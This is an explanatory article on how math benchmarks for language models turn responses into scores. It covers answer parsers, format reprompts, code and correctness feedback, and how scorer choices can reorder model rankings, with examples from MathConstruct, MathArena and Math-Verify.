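# Formatting Retries and Code Feedback in Math Evaluations of Language Models

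## How a math evaluation turns a model's output into a score

A math evaluation of a language model is a test in which software gives the model a set of problems, collects its responses and calculates the percentage it solved. Developers report this score when they release a model, and researchers use it to compare models and track progress. The score depends on how the software runs the test as well as on the model's mathematical ability. If a response contains the right answer in a form the software cannot parse, the software may mark it wrong or prompt the model to write the answer again. If the model writes a short program to check its work, the software may ignore the program or run it and send back the result. These choices can change the score, but they are easy to overlook because few leaderboard readers look at the evaluation code.

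*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper about the MathArena platform for testing models on mathematics, defines a benchmark as a collection of test items plus an evaluation protocol for scoring a model on them. This protocol is the full set of rules for prompting the model, giving it feedback, stopping it and scoring it. The harness, which some sources call a scaffold, is the software that carries out the protocol, including the prompts, tools, retries and limits. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 harnesses in *Towards Evaluation Engineering* and noted that a harness fault is harder to catch than a failed software test because it can appear as only a small shift in an average score, which is hard to tell from a correct result.

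Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, treat every benchmark score as a result of both the model and the harness. They also claim that the harness often matters more than the model, but only for long tasks with many steps of tool use. The harness does much less when a math problem involves one prompt and one response. Retries and rounds of code feedback bring the evaluation closer to those long tasks.

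### One problem, from prompt to verdict

*MathConstruct* (Balunović, Dekoninck et al., 2025) is a benchmark of construction problems, in which a model has to produce a mathematical object with stated properties, such as a matrix or a colouring, and a program checks it. One task adapts a question from the International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC, 2012), which asked for the smallest possible rank of an n×n matrix with zeros on the main diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else. (The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.) The answer is 3 for every n from 3 upwards. A benchmark that checked only the final number would accept a correct guess. With n = 10, MathConstruct requires the model to write a 10×10 matrix of rank at most 3, with zeros on the diagonal and positive real numbers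 everywhere else.

The harness inserts n = 10 into the problem text and appends a formatting instruction, which in the paper's example is "Present your construction as a matrix in LaTeX enclosed in \boxed{}". LaTeX is the typesetting language used for most mathematical writing, and its \boxed command draws a frame around the final answer. The benchmark's general template for matrices is more explicit and gives the LaTeX commands that open and close an array, along with a small example.

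A model that knows some linear algebra might then reason its way to the official solution of IMC, which puts (i − j)² in row i and column j. The diagonal is zero because i = j there, and every other entry is a positive square. Expanding the square gives i² − 2ij + j². Each of those terms corresponds to a matrix of rank 1, and a sum of three such matrices has rank at most 3. The response has to end with something like this:

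```
\boxed{\begin{array}{cccccccccc}
0 & 1 & 4 & 9 & 16 & 25 & 36 & 49 & 64 & 81 \\
1 & 0 & 1 & 4 & 9 & 16 & 25 & 36 & 49 & 64 \\
4 & 1 & 0 & 1 & 4 & 9 & 16 & 25 & 36 & 49 \\
9 & 4 & 1 & 0 & 1 & 4 & 9 & 16 & 25 & 36 \\
16 & 9 & 4 & 1 & 0 & 1 & 4 & 9 & 16 & 25 \\
25 & 16 & 9 & 4 & 1 & 0 & 1 & 4 & 9 & 16 \\
36 & 25 & 16 & 9 & 4 & 1 & 0 & 1 & 4 & 9 \\
49 & 36 & 25 & 16 & 9 & 4 & 1 & 0 & 1 & 4 \\
64 & 49 & 36 & 25 & 16 & 9 & 4 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\
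81 & 64 & 49 & 36 & 25 & 16 & 9 & 4 & 1 & 0
\end{array}}
```

A program called the parser then extracts the final answer from the model's text and turns it into a mathematical object, here ten rows of ten numbers. On many benchmarks, the harness then compares the extracted answer with a stored reference answer. The matrix task has infinitely many right answers (doubling every entry gives another one), so MathConstruct uses a checker instead. The checker tests whether the matrix has ten rows and ten columns, a zero diagonal, positive entries everywhere else, and a rank, computed numerically, of at most 3. A matrix that passes every test earns 1, and any other response earns 0.

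The checker can also have bugs. The code for this one, printed in the paper's appendix, requires the diagonal to be zero and then applies the positivity test to the diagonal too, so as printed it would reject every matrix. The formula in the main text exempts the diagonal from that test. The error is probably only in the printed version, since the team wrote unit tests to confirm that its own solutions pass.

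### From verdicts to a percentage

MathConstruct contains 121 such olympiad-level problems. Balunović and colleagues read about 3,500 problems from 20 competitions, looking for ones where the object is hard to find but easy to check. Many of the problems have a parameter like n, which let the team generate 455 variations. The matrix task with n = 7 and the same task with n = 12 are two variations of one problem. The rule (i − j)² solves both, but a solver who only stumbled on a 7×7 matrix may not be able to solve the second. The team generally left out sizes that make a problem trivial, such as n = 2 in the matrix task, where any matrix has rank at most 3.

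The benchmark scores each of its 455 problem variations as one or zero and combines these scores in two ways. Average accuracy is the share of variations solved within each problem, averaged over the problems. Robust accuracy is the share of problems for which the model solved every variation. If a model solves a problem for three of four matrix sizes, that problem counts as 0.75 toward average accuracy and zero toward robust accuracy. A plain mean over all 455 variations would be a third measure, which gives more weight to problems with more variations.

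The score also depends on chance, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The same prompt can yield a valid matrix in one run and an invalid one in the next, so evaluators with enough resources repeat the test and average the scores. Single-shot accuracy is the score when the harness grades only the first response to each problem, with no feedback or retry.

The MathConstruct problem set has also changed, so scores from different versions are not strictly comparable. The first version, which Balunović and colleagues posted in February 2025, had 126 problems and 475 variations, while their conference abstract gives 127 problems. In an update dated 30 September 2025, the team dropped five problems and corrected the checker for another five. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathConstruct* entry in a database of benchmark results lists the resulting 121 problems and 455 instances. A faulty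 checker gives wrong verdicts under any protocol, and formatting retries do not correct them.

### How a response can score zero

All four of the following responses to the matrix task earn the same 0.

| Response | What reaches the checker | Valid construction in the response? |
|---|---|---|
| A boxed matrix with the first rows, the last row and dots in between | Nothing: the parser stops at the dots | Yes, to a human reader |
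| A sentence giving the rule (i − j)², with no boxed answer | Nothing: the parser finds no box | Yes |
| A boxed matrix of squares that breaks off in row six | Nothing usable | Probably, but unfinished |
| A boxed matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere | A complete 10×10 matrix | No: its rank is 10 |

Mathematicians write large matrices with dots, as the official IMC solution does, but a model that copied that matrix into the box would get a parser error. If the answer is missing, the model may have left out the box, given up, or declared that no such matrix exists. A response that breaks off has usually hit a length limit. MathConstruct stopped most models at 16,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and a model that reasons at length can reach that limit before it writes the last row.

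An output is unparseable if the parser can't extract a usable answer from it, whether or not the mathematics is right. The matrix with dots, the unboxed rule and the truncated matrix are all examples. Balunović and colleagues use "unparseable" more narrowly. Their error analysis has separate labels for responses that contain no solution, reject the premise of the question or break the formatting instructions, but none specifically for truncation.

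Some failures are hard to classify because the model's mathematics is right but its written answer is wrong. For example, a model might find a valid matrix with irrational entries and round them to two decimal places. The parser can read the matrix, but the rounding will almost certainly have destroyed the exact dependence between the rows, so the checker computes a rank well above 3 and returns 0.

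A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish wrong answers from unparseable ones. Two models could each score 50% on 100 problems. If Model A's other 50 responses are all readable but wrong, it found valid answers to exactly 50% of the problems. If Model B's other 50 consist of 10 wrong answers and 40 unparseable responses, it found valid answers to between 50% and 90%, depending on how many of the unparseable responses contain one. In general, if a share c of the responses is scored correct and a share u is unparseable, the model found valid answers to between c and c + u of the problems. When u is larger than the gap between two models' scores, we can't tell from the scores alone which model is better at the mathematics.

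### What a harness can send back to the model

A harness can return a message and let the model continue instead of immediately recording a zero. These messages differ in what information they give the model.

Messages about form show whether the parser could read the answer and, if not, why. The usual example is a format reprompt, a follow-up message that tells the model the parser could not read its answer and asks for it again.

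In a code round, the model writes code, the harness runs it, and the model receives the output. If the code fails, the model receives an error trace, a message describing the error and where it occurred.

Correctness feedback is any message that depends on whether the submitted answer was graded as correct. It sometimes also explains why the answer is wrong. Even a bare "try again" counts if the harness sends it only after wrong answers, because it reveals that the answer was wrong.

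The matrix of ones with a zero diagonal shows how similar code feedback and correctness feedback can be. The matrix is readable, so no format reprompt follows. In a code round, the model could compute the matrix's rank and find that it is 10. With correctness feedback, it could receive the checker's message that the rank is 10 and exceeds 3. The model learns the same fact either way, but in the code round it has to think of testing the rank and write a test that works, whereas with correctness feedback the benchmark supplies the test. MathConstruct's default protocol withholds the checker from the model, and Balunović and colleagues compare this to the position of human contestants.

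The line between formatting and correctness can also blur. If a model boxes a matrix with nine rows, the checker returns an error saying that the number of rows is not 10. Although this error seems to be about layout, it comes from checking the answer, so a harness that passed it on as a formatting hint would reveal to the model that its answer had failed.

In an infrastructure retry, the harness repeats a request because the service that hosts the model timed out or returned an error. This gives the model no new information and no second attempt at the problem, provided that the harness repeats only failed requests. If it also repeated requests whenever a response was truncated, it would give the model extra attempts.

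### Measurement error or added help

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through the choice of prompt, settings, tools and number of attempts. Underelicitation occurs when the way a test is run produces a score below what the model can do. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists model settings and tool configuration among the details that can make measured performance differ from true performance, and recommends looking for such errors almost as an adversary would. Before publishing a score, the MathArena team tries where possible to reproduce the score reported by the model's developer, and withholds its own until it has explained or resolved any discrepancy. This is a good way to notice a score that is too low, but it protects less against one that is too high, since the developer's own protocol may have been generous.

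The main question about any retry is whether it removes a measurement error or gives the model help that changes what the test measures. The model that stated the rule (i − j)² in a sentence and boxed nothing had finished the mathematics before it received a format reprompt. The retry got it to write out the hundred numbers so that the harness could score them. Another model might use up its tokens on a failed search and never reach an answer. The same reprompt gives it a fresh allowance of tokens, which it uses to find the construction. Its score rises by the same amount, but because of new mathematical work. The reprompt's wording is identical in both cases, but they can often be distinguished by comparing the responses before and after it.

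Whether a model should get a retry just to fix its formatting depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If it measures how often the model delivers a usable construction unaided, a badly formatted answer should score zero. The prompt specified the format, following instructions is a skill, and a user whose software needs a readable matrix can't use a sentence describing one, even if the sentence is correct. If the benchmark is meant to test mathematical reasoning, the model shouldn't lose points for a missing box. Single-shot accuracy measures how often the model delivers a usable construction, which can be well below how often it finds one. Allowing format reprompts brings the score closer to how often the model finds a construction, but the score may be too high if the second response contains mathematics that the first did not.

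## Reading the answer before asking the model again

When a parser rejects a response, either the response or the parser may be at fault. An evaluator can find out which by running a better parser over the saved responses. It makes sense to do this before asking the model again, because reparsing costs almost nothing and gives the model no second attempt, while a new request costs money and can lead the model to change its mathematical work.

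### How a parser reads an answer

Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and a response ends with `\boxed{\left(\dfrac{1}{2}\right)}`. The parser extracts the contents of the box. (Some parsers look for a label such as "Answer:" instead, or accept either.) It then removes LaTeX that affects only appearance. Here, `\left` and `\right` resize the brackets, and `\dfrac` prints a larger fraction than `\frac`. Finally, the parser converts the remaining text into the number 1/2 and tests whether that is equivalent to the reference.

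The equivalence test can be strict or loose. A string comparison checks whether two cleaned-up texts match character by character, so it rejects 0.5. A symbolic comparison uses computer algebra to check whether two expressions have the same value, so it accepts 0.5 and would also accept 2√2 where the reference is √8.

According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the MathArena team built its parser on SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, and uses it on problems with a single unambiguous answer. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US high-school contest, is an integer from 0 to 999, so the parser has little to convert and the main risk is that it extracts the wrong number.

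MathConstruct needs a more elaborate parser because its answers include lists and matrices. Balunović and colleagues wrote a recursive one, which parses an object and then its parts in the same way. Given the boxed text `(1,2),(3,4)`, the parser cuts at the first comma and gets `(1`, which is not a valid number, list or matrix, so it extends the piece to the next comma and gets `(1,2)`, a valid list. For a matrix, it looks for a LaTeX array or matrix environment, splits the contents at the double backslashes that end each row, and parses each row as a list.

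Models often add extra brackets, such as `((1,2,3))` for `1,2,3`. The parser compares the answer's nesting depth with that of the benchmark's own solution and converts the answer to match where it easily can. It also checks that each entry has the expected type, so it fails on a matrix that contains dots. Balunović and colleagues list such dots among the most common errors. A more lenient parser could try to fill in the missing entries from the pattern, but it would then do part of the mathematics, and the model's score would depend on the parser's guess.

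The team also tested the whole pipeline by giving a language model the solution to each problem and checking that the model's answer passed. Since the model had nothing left to solve, a failure pointed to unclear formatting instructions, the parser or the checker. This test can't reveal every odd format that a model produces when it works unaided, and the team found some of those only by reading responses.

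### How far a score can move when only the scorer changes

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that is no longer active, is the best-known historical case. Its mathematics test used 1,324 hard competition problems and required models to include the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." In February 2025, Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* announced new results for all 3,751 models ever submitted, after the company replaced the old evaluator with Math-Verify, its library for extracting and comparing mathematical answers.

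The old evaluator had failed at every stage. It couldn't extract an answer from "So it's \frac{1}{9}", convert most intervals or matrices, or match "k = 1" with 1. Math-Verify credited models with 61 more solved problems on average, a gain of 4.66 percentage points, but the gains varied widely between model families. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled. The DeepSeek models gained so much because they usually boxed their answers, and the old evaluator couldn't read boxes. The top 20 changed almost completely. It is unclear from Hugging Face's announcement whether the team rescored saved responses or generated new ones, so new sampling may explain a little of the change.

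*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (May 2026) removes that doubt by applying three scorers to the same responses from two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. There were eight responses to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and in two years of AIME. The prompt called for a last line beginning "Answer:", but the Qwen3 models had learned in training to box their answers. The strictest scorer looked only for the label and compared strings. The second also compared strings, but accepted a boxed answer when it found no label. The third was Math-Verify with its default settings.

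| Test | Model | Label only, strings | Label or box, strings | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-14B | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-14B | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 2.92% | 65.42% | 66.67% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-14B | 2.92% | 68.75% | 70.42% |

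On MATH-500, the larger model leads by 16.5 points under the strictest scorer and trails by 6.4 and 1.8 points under the other two. That lead probably reflects only how often it wrote the label. Math-Verify adds 18 to 23 points over string comparison on MATH-500, but at most 3.3 on AIME, where the answers are integers and have few equivalent forms. An evaluator can therefore look at a benchmark's reference answers to judge whether it needs symbolic comparison.

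The analysis credits all of that 18 to 23 points to symbolic equivalence, but Math-Verify also extracts answers differently, which could account for some of those points. The analysis also doesn't count the wrong answers that the looser scorers accepted, so the highest score in a given row isn't necessarily the most accurate.

The choice of scorer can reverse the apparent effect of training. After training with CRISP, a method for shortening a model's reasoning, Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the strictest scorer but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under Math-Verify. Training made the model's answers plainer, and more of them used the "Answer:" label as instructed, without a box. With its default settings, Math-Verify misses some of these answers, including names, multiple-choice letters and fractions written without LaTeX. A second pass that looked for the label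 recovered 3.23 points, nearly all of the apparent loss.

Outside mathematics, *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026), which describes the evaluation library AuditKIT, reports a similar reordering on 100 sentiment-classification examples. Extracting the label with a regular expression (a text-matching pattern) raised Llama-2-13B from 58% to 91% and moved Qwen2.5-14B past Llama-3.1-8B into first place. The differences between models after extraction were not statistically significant, so the result shows that extraction can change scores a lot but doesn't establish which model is best.

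### Why uneven errors do the most damage

If a parser failed equally often on every model, it would lower all the scores but mostly preserve their order. *Beyond Benchmarks* makes this point in general terms: for ranking models, it matters more that a metric is unbiased than that it is accurate. Let p be the share of problems a model really answered correctly, m the share of those correct answers that the scorer misses, and f the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. The measured accuracy is then

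p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose two models have true accuracies of 80% and 76%, and the scorer accepts no wrong answers. If it misses 10% of both models' correct answers, they score 72% and 68.4%, and the better model still leads. But if it misses 10% of the first model's correct answers and only 2% of the second's, they score 72% and 74.5%, and the weaker model leads.

The bias can also affect some languages more than others. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) tested models on 250 grade-school problems in eleven languages, at first using a widely used script to extract the answers. The script treated a full stop as a decimal point, so it read the French "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. When the team changed only the extraction, GPT-5's score in French rose from 80.0% to 90.0%, while its English score stayed at 97.6%. Gemma 3 27B rose from 45.2% to 86.4% in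 Bengali, mainly because the new script could read Bengali digits. A researcher using the old script could have concluded that these models were much worse at mathematics in French or Bengali. After the team also corrected faulty translations and ambiguous questions, GPT-5 scored at least 98.4% in every language, so this test is no longer very informative about the strongest models.

### Repairs that need nothing more from the tested model

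The repair that takes the least compute is a more tolerant parser. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, built one for 14 basic tasks, such as sorting a list or finding its mean, and used it on 53 models. It looks for a box, then a phrase such as "The answer is", then a code block or other markup, and finally falls back on task-specific rules. It also checks that it hasn't just copied a number from the question. They report that it extracted answers successfully 98.7% of the time.

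Each fallback makes the parser more likely to extract something other than the model's final answer. Peter and colleagues took the last number in the response, and they acknowledge that it's easy to construct cases where this goes wrong. The rule extracts 3 from "The tickets cost 42 dollars for 3 people" and 42 from "The total is 40, not 42". If the reference is 42, the parser marks the second response correct even though its answer is 40, which is a false acceptance. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports a real false acceptance, in which a response mentioned −2, the reference answer, and then gave 1 as its final answer.

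Symbolic comparison can also accept answers it should reject. One of the successes in the Qwen3 analysis is a response of x² − 2x + 1 where the reference is (x − 1)². The two are equal, but if the problem was to factor x² − 2x + 1, the model could pass by repeating the expression it was given. Math-Verify also accepts 0.333333 for 1/3, which is reasonable unless the problem requires an exact answer. The evaluator has to decide what counts as equivalent, and the right choice can depend on the problem.

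Another repair is to have a second model copy out the final answer and then use code to compare it with the reference. This handles unusual phrasing and keeps the comparison reproducible. AuditKIT supports it, although Arora and colleagues used a regular expression in their sentiment study. The extracting model may do more than copy, however. If it expands the rule (i − j)² into the hundred entries, or corrects an arithmetic slip, the score measures its work as well as the tested model's. Withholding the problem and the reference answer from the extracting model makes this less likely, as does requiring an exact quotation from the response, which code can check.

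A model judge goes further and decides whether the response matches the reference. Lee and colleagues used one after their parser, even with SymPy, kept missing correct answers in MATH-500 responses written as JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX documents. Their judge, GPT-5.4 nano, received the response and the reference answer. It accepted "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" for "3,5,7", and 864 for "864 in²". The parser had rejected both.

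In 3.3% of free-form responses and 10.5% of Markdown responses, the judge accepted an answer that the parser had rejected. The reverse happened in only about 0.1% of responses, whatever the format. These counts alone don't prove that the judge was right, since an overly generous judge would produce the same pattern. But Lee and colleagues inspected responses by hand and found correct answers that the parser couldn't handle, which makes parser failure the better explanation.

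Model judges can still favour certain models, and they can be too generous. The MathArena team found that judges tended to be too generous when grading proofs, so it used the lowest of three judges' scores. Comparing two final answers is much easier than grading a proof, but a judge that reads the whole response may still give credit for good reasoning that ends in the wrong number. Showing the judge only the last part of the response reduces that risk.

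MathArena checks final answers with both the parser and a judge, and a person reviews every case in which they disagree, which is fewer than 1% of answers. The platform also asks models to restate answers that the parser can't read, so the low disagreement rate probably depends partly on that step. It's still good evidence that a well-maintained parser can handle current models' output on problems with short answers. Reviewing disagreements can't catch errors that the parser and judge share, so it's worth also checking a small random sample of the answers on which they agree.

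### The cost of demanding a format

An evaluator might try to avoid these problems by imposing a strict format. Lee and colleagues measured how much this lowers a model's performance. They define the format tax as performance when the model answers freely minus performance when it has to use a given format. On MATH-500, the average loss was 10.1 points with their parser and 6.6 with the judge, so about a third of the apparent loss in mathematical ability came from the parser misreading answers.

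The rest of the loss seems to be real. Averaged over the four formats, the six open-weight models tested lost between 5 and 10 points on MATH-500 when they answered in one pass without a separate reasoning phase. When the models could reason first, the change ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 1. Most of the loss came from the instruction in the prompt. Across the reasoning tasks, a prompt with the format rules and examples lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Adding software that blocked any token that would break the format raised the share of validly formatted responses from 55.7% to 92.2%, but lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points, from 57.3% to 55.7%.

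Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when only the prompt specified the format. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59.4 points on MATH-500 when the software forced it to write XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation.

These experiments put the whole response into a structure with separate fields for reasoning and answer, so they don't show that asking a model to box its final answer hurts performance. The sensible choice for an evaluator is to make a light request like this and use a parser that tolerates small departures from it.

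### Counting unparseable answers as wrong or dropping them

Some answers will remain unparseable after every repair. The evaluator can count them as wrong or drop them from the calculation, and this choice can change how the models rank.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unparseable | Accuracy if unparseable counts as wrong | Accuracy if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 75% |
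| B | 68 | 30 | 2 | 68% | 69.4% |

Model B leads if unparseable answers count as wrong, and Model A leads if the evaluator drops them. If a share c of responses is correct and a share u is unparseable, accuracy is c under the first rule and c/(1 − u) under the second. The second figure estimates how often the model found the answer only if its unparseable responses would have been right as often as its readable ones, which is usually optimistic. Models tend to run out of tokens on harder problems, so dropping truncated responses removes many of the problems a model was most likely to get wrong. Dropping unparseable responses also raises the score of a model that gives no answer when it is unsure.

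When Lee and colleagues compare the parser with the judge, they leave responses that the judge didn't score out of the percentages. The judge scored between 4,965 and 4,981 responses per format, out of what should be 5,000 (ten models on 500 problems), so the effect is tiny. AuditKIT excludes results with missing evidence as a general policy. If it can't parse a judge's verdict, it records an error instead of a zero. It leaves unscored results out of the average and reports how many there were.

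That policy makes sense when the grading itself fails, since a judge's garbled verdict isn't evidence about the tested model. It makes less sense when the tested model didn't give a readable answer. In that case, evaluators should keep the response in the denominator of the main score, count it as wrong, and report the share of unparseable answers alongside.

### When a better parser is enough

Fixing the parser is enough when the response already contains the complete answer and someone could copy it out without doing any mathematics or choosing between candidates. This includes responses with an unusual fraction command, a clearly labelled answer that isn't boxed, extra brackets or Bengali digits. The evaluator should apply the fix to every model's saved responses and read a sample of the changed verdicts, including any that changed from wrong to right.

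A parser should report a response as unparseable if someone would have to calculate, guess or choose to get an answer from it, because only the model can supply what is missing. This applies to the truncated matrix, the matrix with dots and the unboxed rule (i − j)², even though a reader can see how to complete them. It also applies to a response that offers both 12 and 13 without settling on either. The evaluator can then record a zero or ask the model again.

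## Asking the model to fix a formatting error

Saved responses that are still unreadable after an evaluator reparses them need something only the model can supply, such as the missing rows of a matrix or a choice between two candidates. A format reprompt asks the model for this information. Depending on the reprompt's wording and limits, the model either writes down an answer it already had or gets another attempt at the problem. The MathConstruct and MathArena reprompts differ on this point, although both projects come from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT.

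### MathConstruct's parser feedback

In MathConstruct's default protocol, the harness looks for a boxed answer in each response and parses it. If it finds no box or can't parse the contents, it sends a follow-up message. It sends at most two per problem, so a model can give up to three responses. The exchange ends once the harness can parse an answer, even if the answer is wrong.

The message first gives the parser's error. It then asks the model to "format your reply accurately" and repeats the formatting instructions from the original prompt. Balunović and colleagues wrote a specific error for each kind of fault:

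- If there is no box, the error says so and adds that the final solution has to be in one.
- If an entry isn't a number, the error names the types the parser expected and quotes what it found, for example the LaTeX command for dots.
- If the brackets are nested to the wrong depth and the parser can't easily convert them, the error gives the correct depth and the answer as parsed.

If a model boxed a 10×10 matrix with dots in it, a detailed error message would identify the dots as the cause of the failure and show again how to write a full array. A message of only "invalid answer" would not indicate whether the box, the brackets or the numbers were at fault.

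The message doesn't include an instruction to stop working on the problem, and each response has its own token limit, which for OpenAI's o1 was 32,000 instead of the usual 16,000. In the paper's analysis of output length, o1 has a cluster of attempts at around 40,000 tokens. Of these, 35% were correct, which Balunović and colleagues attribute to problems where o1 corrected itself after feedback. Since one response could contain at most 32,000 tokens, o1 used about 8,000 or more in the follow-ups. All but one of the benchmark's own solutions are at most 4,000 characters long, so o1 was probably doing more than copying out a finished answer.

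### What the feedback did to o3-mini's score

Balunović and colleagues compared the errors of two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Alibaba's open model QwQ, before and after parser feedback. o3-mini often gave unparseable answers at first, and feedback improved its accuracy by "+15%". This almost certainly means percentage points, because the same paper describes o3-mini's lead over o1, 60.5% to 44.9%, as a 15% margin, and that gap is 15.6 points. In that case, o3-mini would have scored about 45.5% on its first responses alone, compared with 52.6% if the gain were relative. Roughly 15% or more of those responses would also have been unparseable, because only unparseable ones could change from wrong to right.

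Without reprompts, o3-mini would have scored about 0.6 points above o1's 44.9%, which includes the benefit of reprompts. Reprompts can't lower a score here, since an unreadable answer scores zero anyway. If neither model had received them, o1 would therefore have scored 44.9% or less, and o3-mini would still have led by some unknown amount. The ranking would be less reliable if a leaderboard combined o3-mini's score from a harness without reprompts with o1's from a harness with them. The 0.6-point gap is less than one problem out of 121, and a rerun could easily put o1 first.

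Feedback didn't make QwQ's answers more readable. Balunović and colleagues conclude that the model couldn't understand and follow the instructions. That may be right, but the result would be the same if QwQ had hit the 16,000-token limit on every attempt, and their error categories don't separate truncation from other failures. In 13% of its errors, QwQ stated that no solution existed.

o3-mini's 15-point gain may include more than recovered formatting errors. Both models often left out the box or got stuck in their first response, and Balunović and colleagues report that in many cases the models fixed this by trying again or making an educated guess. The researchers don't say how much of the gain came from new attempts. Guessing probably contributed little, because they chose problems whose answers are hard to guess, but a second try at the mathematics could have contributed a lot.

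These models date from 2024 and early 2025. In the update of 30 September 2025, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort reached 82.0%. The update gives only that final score, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 still needed the reprompts. In the results that Balunović and colleagues released for individual problem variations, GPT-5 has 81.1%, and o3-mini has two scores, 59.6% with the label "high" and 45.3% without it. The label suggests that the two scores differ in reasoning effort, so the 45.3% shouldn't be read as o3-mini's score before feedback, even though it is close to 45.5%.

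### MathArena's follow-up prompt

According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the MathArena team added its reprompt because Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its final answer in a box, however detailed the prompt was. The reprompt asks for the answer again in the right format, and the team has since used it for every model. The team lists this case as one of its examples of underelicitation.

The harness sends this message whenever the parser finds a formatting error. The message tells the model to box its final answer based on the conversation so far, without reasoning about the problem again or using tools, and to box the word "None" if it never found an answer. It also warns that boxes in the model's thinking don't count, which matters for models that write the answer in their hidden reasoning but leave it out of the visible reply.

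| | MathConstruct | MathArena |
|---|---|---|
| Names the specific error | Yes | No |
| Repeats the full formatting instructions | Yes | Only the request for a box |
| Allows more work on the problem | Yes, by not forbidding it | No |
| Offers a way to admit having no answer | No | Yes, "None" |

The option to answer "None" is useful because a model that has no answer will usually guess if told to give one, and an evaluator can't tell that guess from a result the model had already worked out. With this option, the model can honestly report that it has no answer, and the harness can count the problem as unsolved.

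MathArena's wording suits answers such as 42 or √3/2 better than it suits constructions. A model that described its 10×10 matrix as (i − j)² hasn't written out the hundred entries, so it can't simply extract them from its earlier reasoning. If it strictly obeys the ban on reasoning, it may reply "None" to a problem it has solved. MathConstruct's more permissive message avoids this failure but also lets the model do new mathematics.

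A reasoning model may also ignore an instruction not to reason and start thinking before it answers. To get a pure restatement, the harness should turn thinking off for the follow-up or cap the length of the thinking.

### What a second request recovers

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tested a second request of this restricted kind. Their method, Answer Regeneration, gives a model its original prompt and its own response, followed by the word "Answer:", with reasoning switched off. They applied it to every response, including the readable ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, five open models scored 1.2 to 5.0 points higher with this method than with the best hand-written extraction rule. The method also ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size, whereas the extraction rules ranked the 14-billion-parameter model above the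 32-billion one.

Part of such a gain could come from responses that broke off before the model had finished thinking, since a forced answer to a four-option question is right a quarter of the time by luck. For Qwen3-32B, only 2.8% of responses were unfinished, and the best extraction rule already scored 37.1% of those as correct. Getting all the other unfinished responses right would add 1.8 points, so at least 3.2 of the model's 5.0 points came from complete responses. Jo and colleagues also labelled 300 disagreements by hand and found that the regenerated answer matched the one in the model's reasoning far more often than the extracted answer did. They acknowledge that a regenerated answer can differ from one the model had stated explicitly, which is a reason to send the second request only after parsing has failed.

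Truncated solutions are harder to recover. Huang and Liu (2026) tested this in *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*. They first gave 800 problems from seven areas of mathematics to Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with hidden thinking disabled and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The parser found no final answer in 201 responses. Three of those stated a conclusion in notation the parser didn't support, and the other 198 had hit the token limit.

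For each of the 198 problems, they asked the same model, in a new conversation, to give its final answer on one line and within 32 tokens. They varied the rest of the request.

| Contents of the second request | Correct out of 198 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 18 | 9.09% |
| Question and the model's own draft | 67 | 33.84% |
| Question and four candidate answers | 92 | 46.46% |
| Question, draft and candidates | 118 | 59.60% |

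Only the first two rows resemble a format reprompt. The question-only row measures how much the model gains from another chance to answer, with no room for working. Adding the draft raised the score by another 24.75 points, so the unfinished text contained something useful. Over all 800 problems, a retry with the draft would have raised the score by 8.4 points, compared with 2.3 points for a retry without it.

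The retries in the rows with candidate answers weren't fair. Every list contained the reference answer and three wrong ones, so the harness had to know the answer to write the request, and the model only had to recognise it. A random pick would be right 25% of the time, and a model can also test each candidate in the problem or rule some out by size or sign. Huang and Liu included these lists to separate the value of the draft from that of other information, and they don't claim that an evaluator should supply them.

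It's unclear how often the draft already contained the answer. A text search found a match for the reference answer in 87 of the 198 drafts, but some matches may have been unrelated numbers. Huang and Liu avoid claiming that the model had already solved the problems it later got right. As a comparison, they made the same request for 200 problems where the first response had been readable. The model answered 192 of them correctly when given the earlier response, and 61 when given only the question. It seems to restate an answer reliably when the earlier response contains one. The much lower figure for truncated drafts suggests that most of them had not reached an answer, though those problems were probably harder too.

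Huang and Liu also shortened the drafts to see which part mattered. The full draft led to 118 correct answers, and omitting the draft led to 92. When they kept only about 580 tokens, the end of the draft led to 116 correct answers and the beginning to 96. They measured this only with the candidate answers supplied, so the difference in a fair retry could be larger or smaller. Still, an evaluator who has to shorten a long response before sending it back should keep the end.

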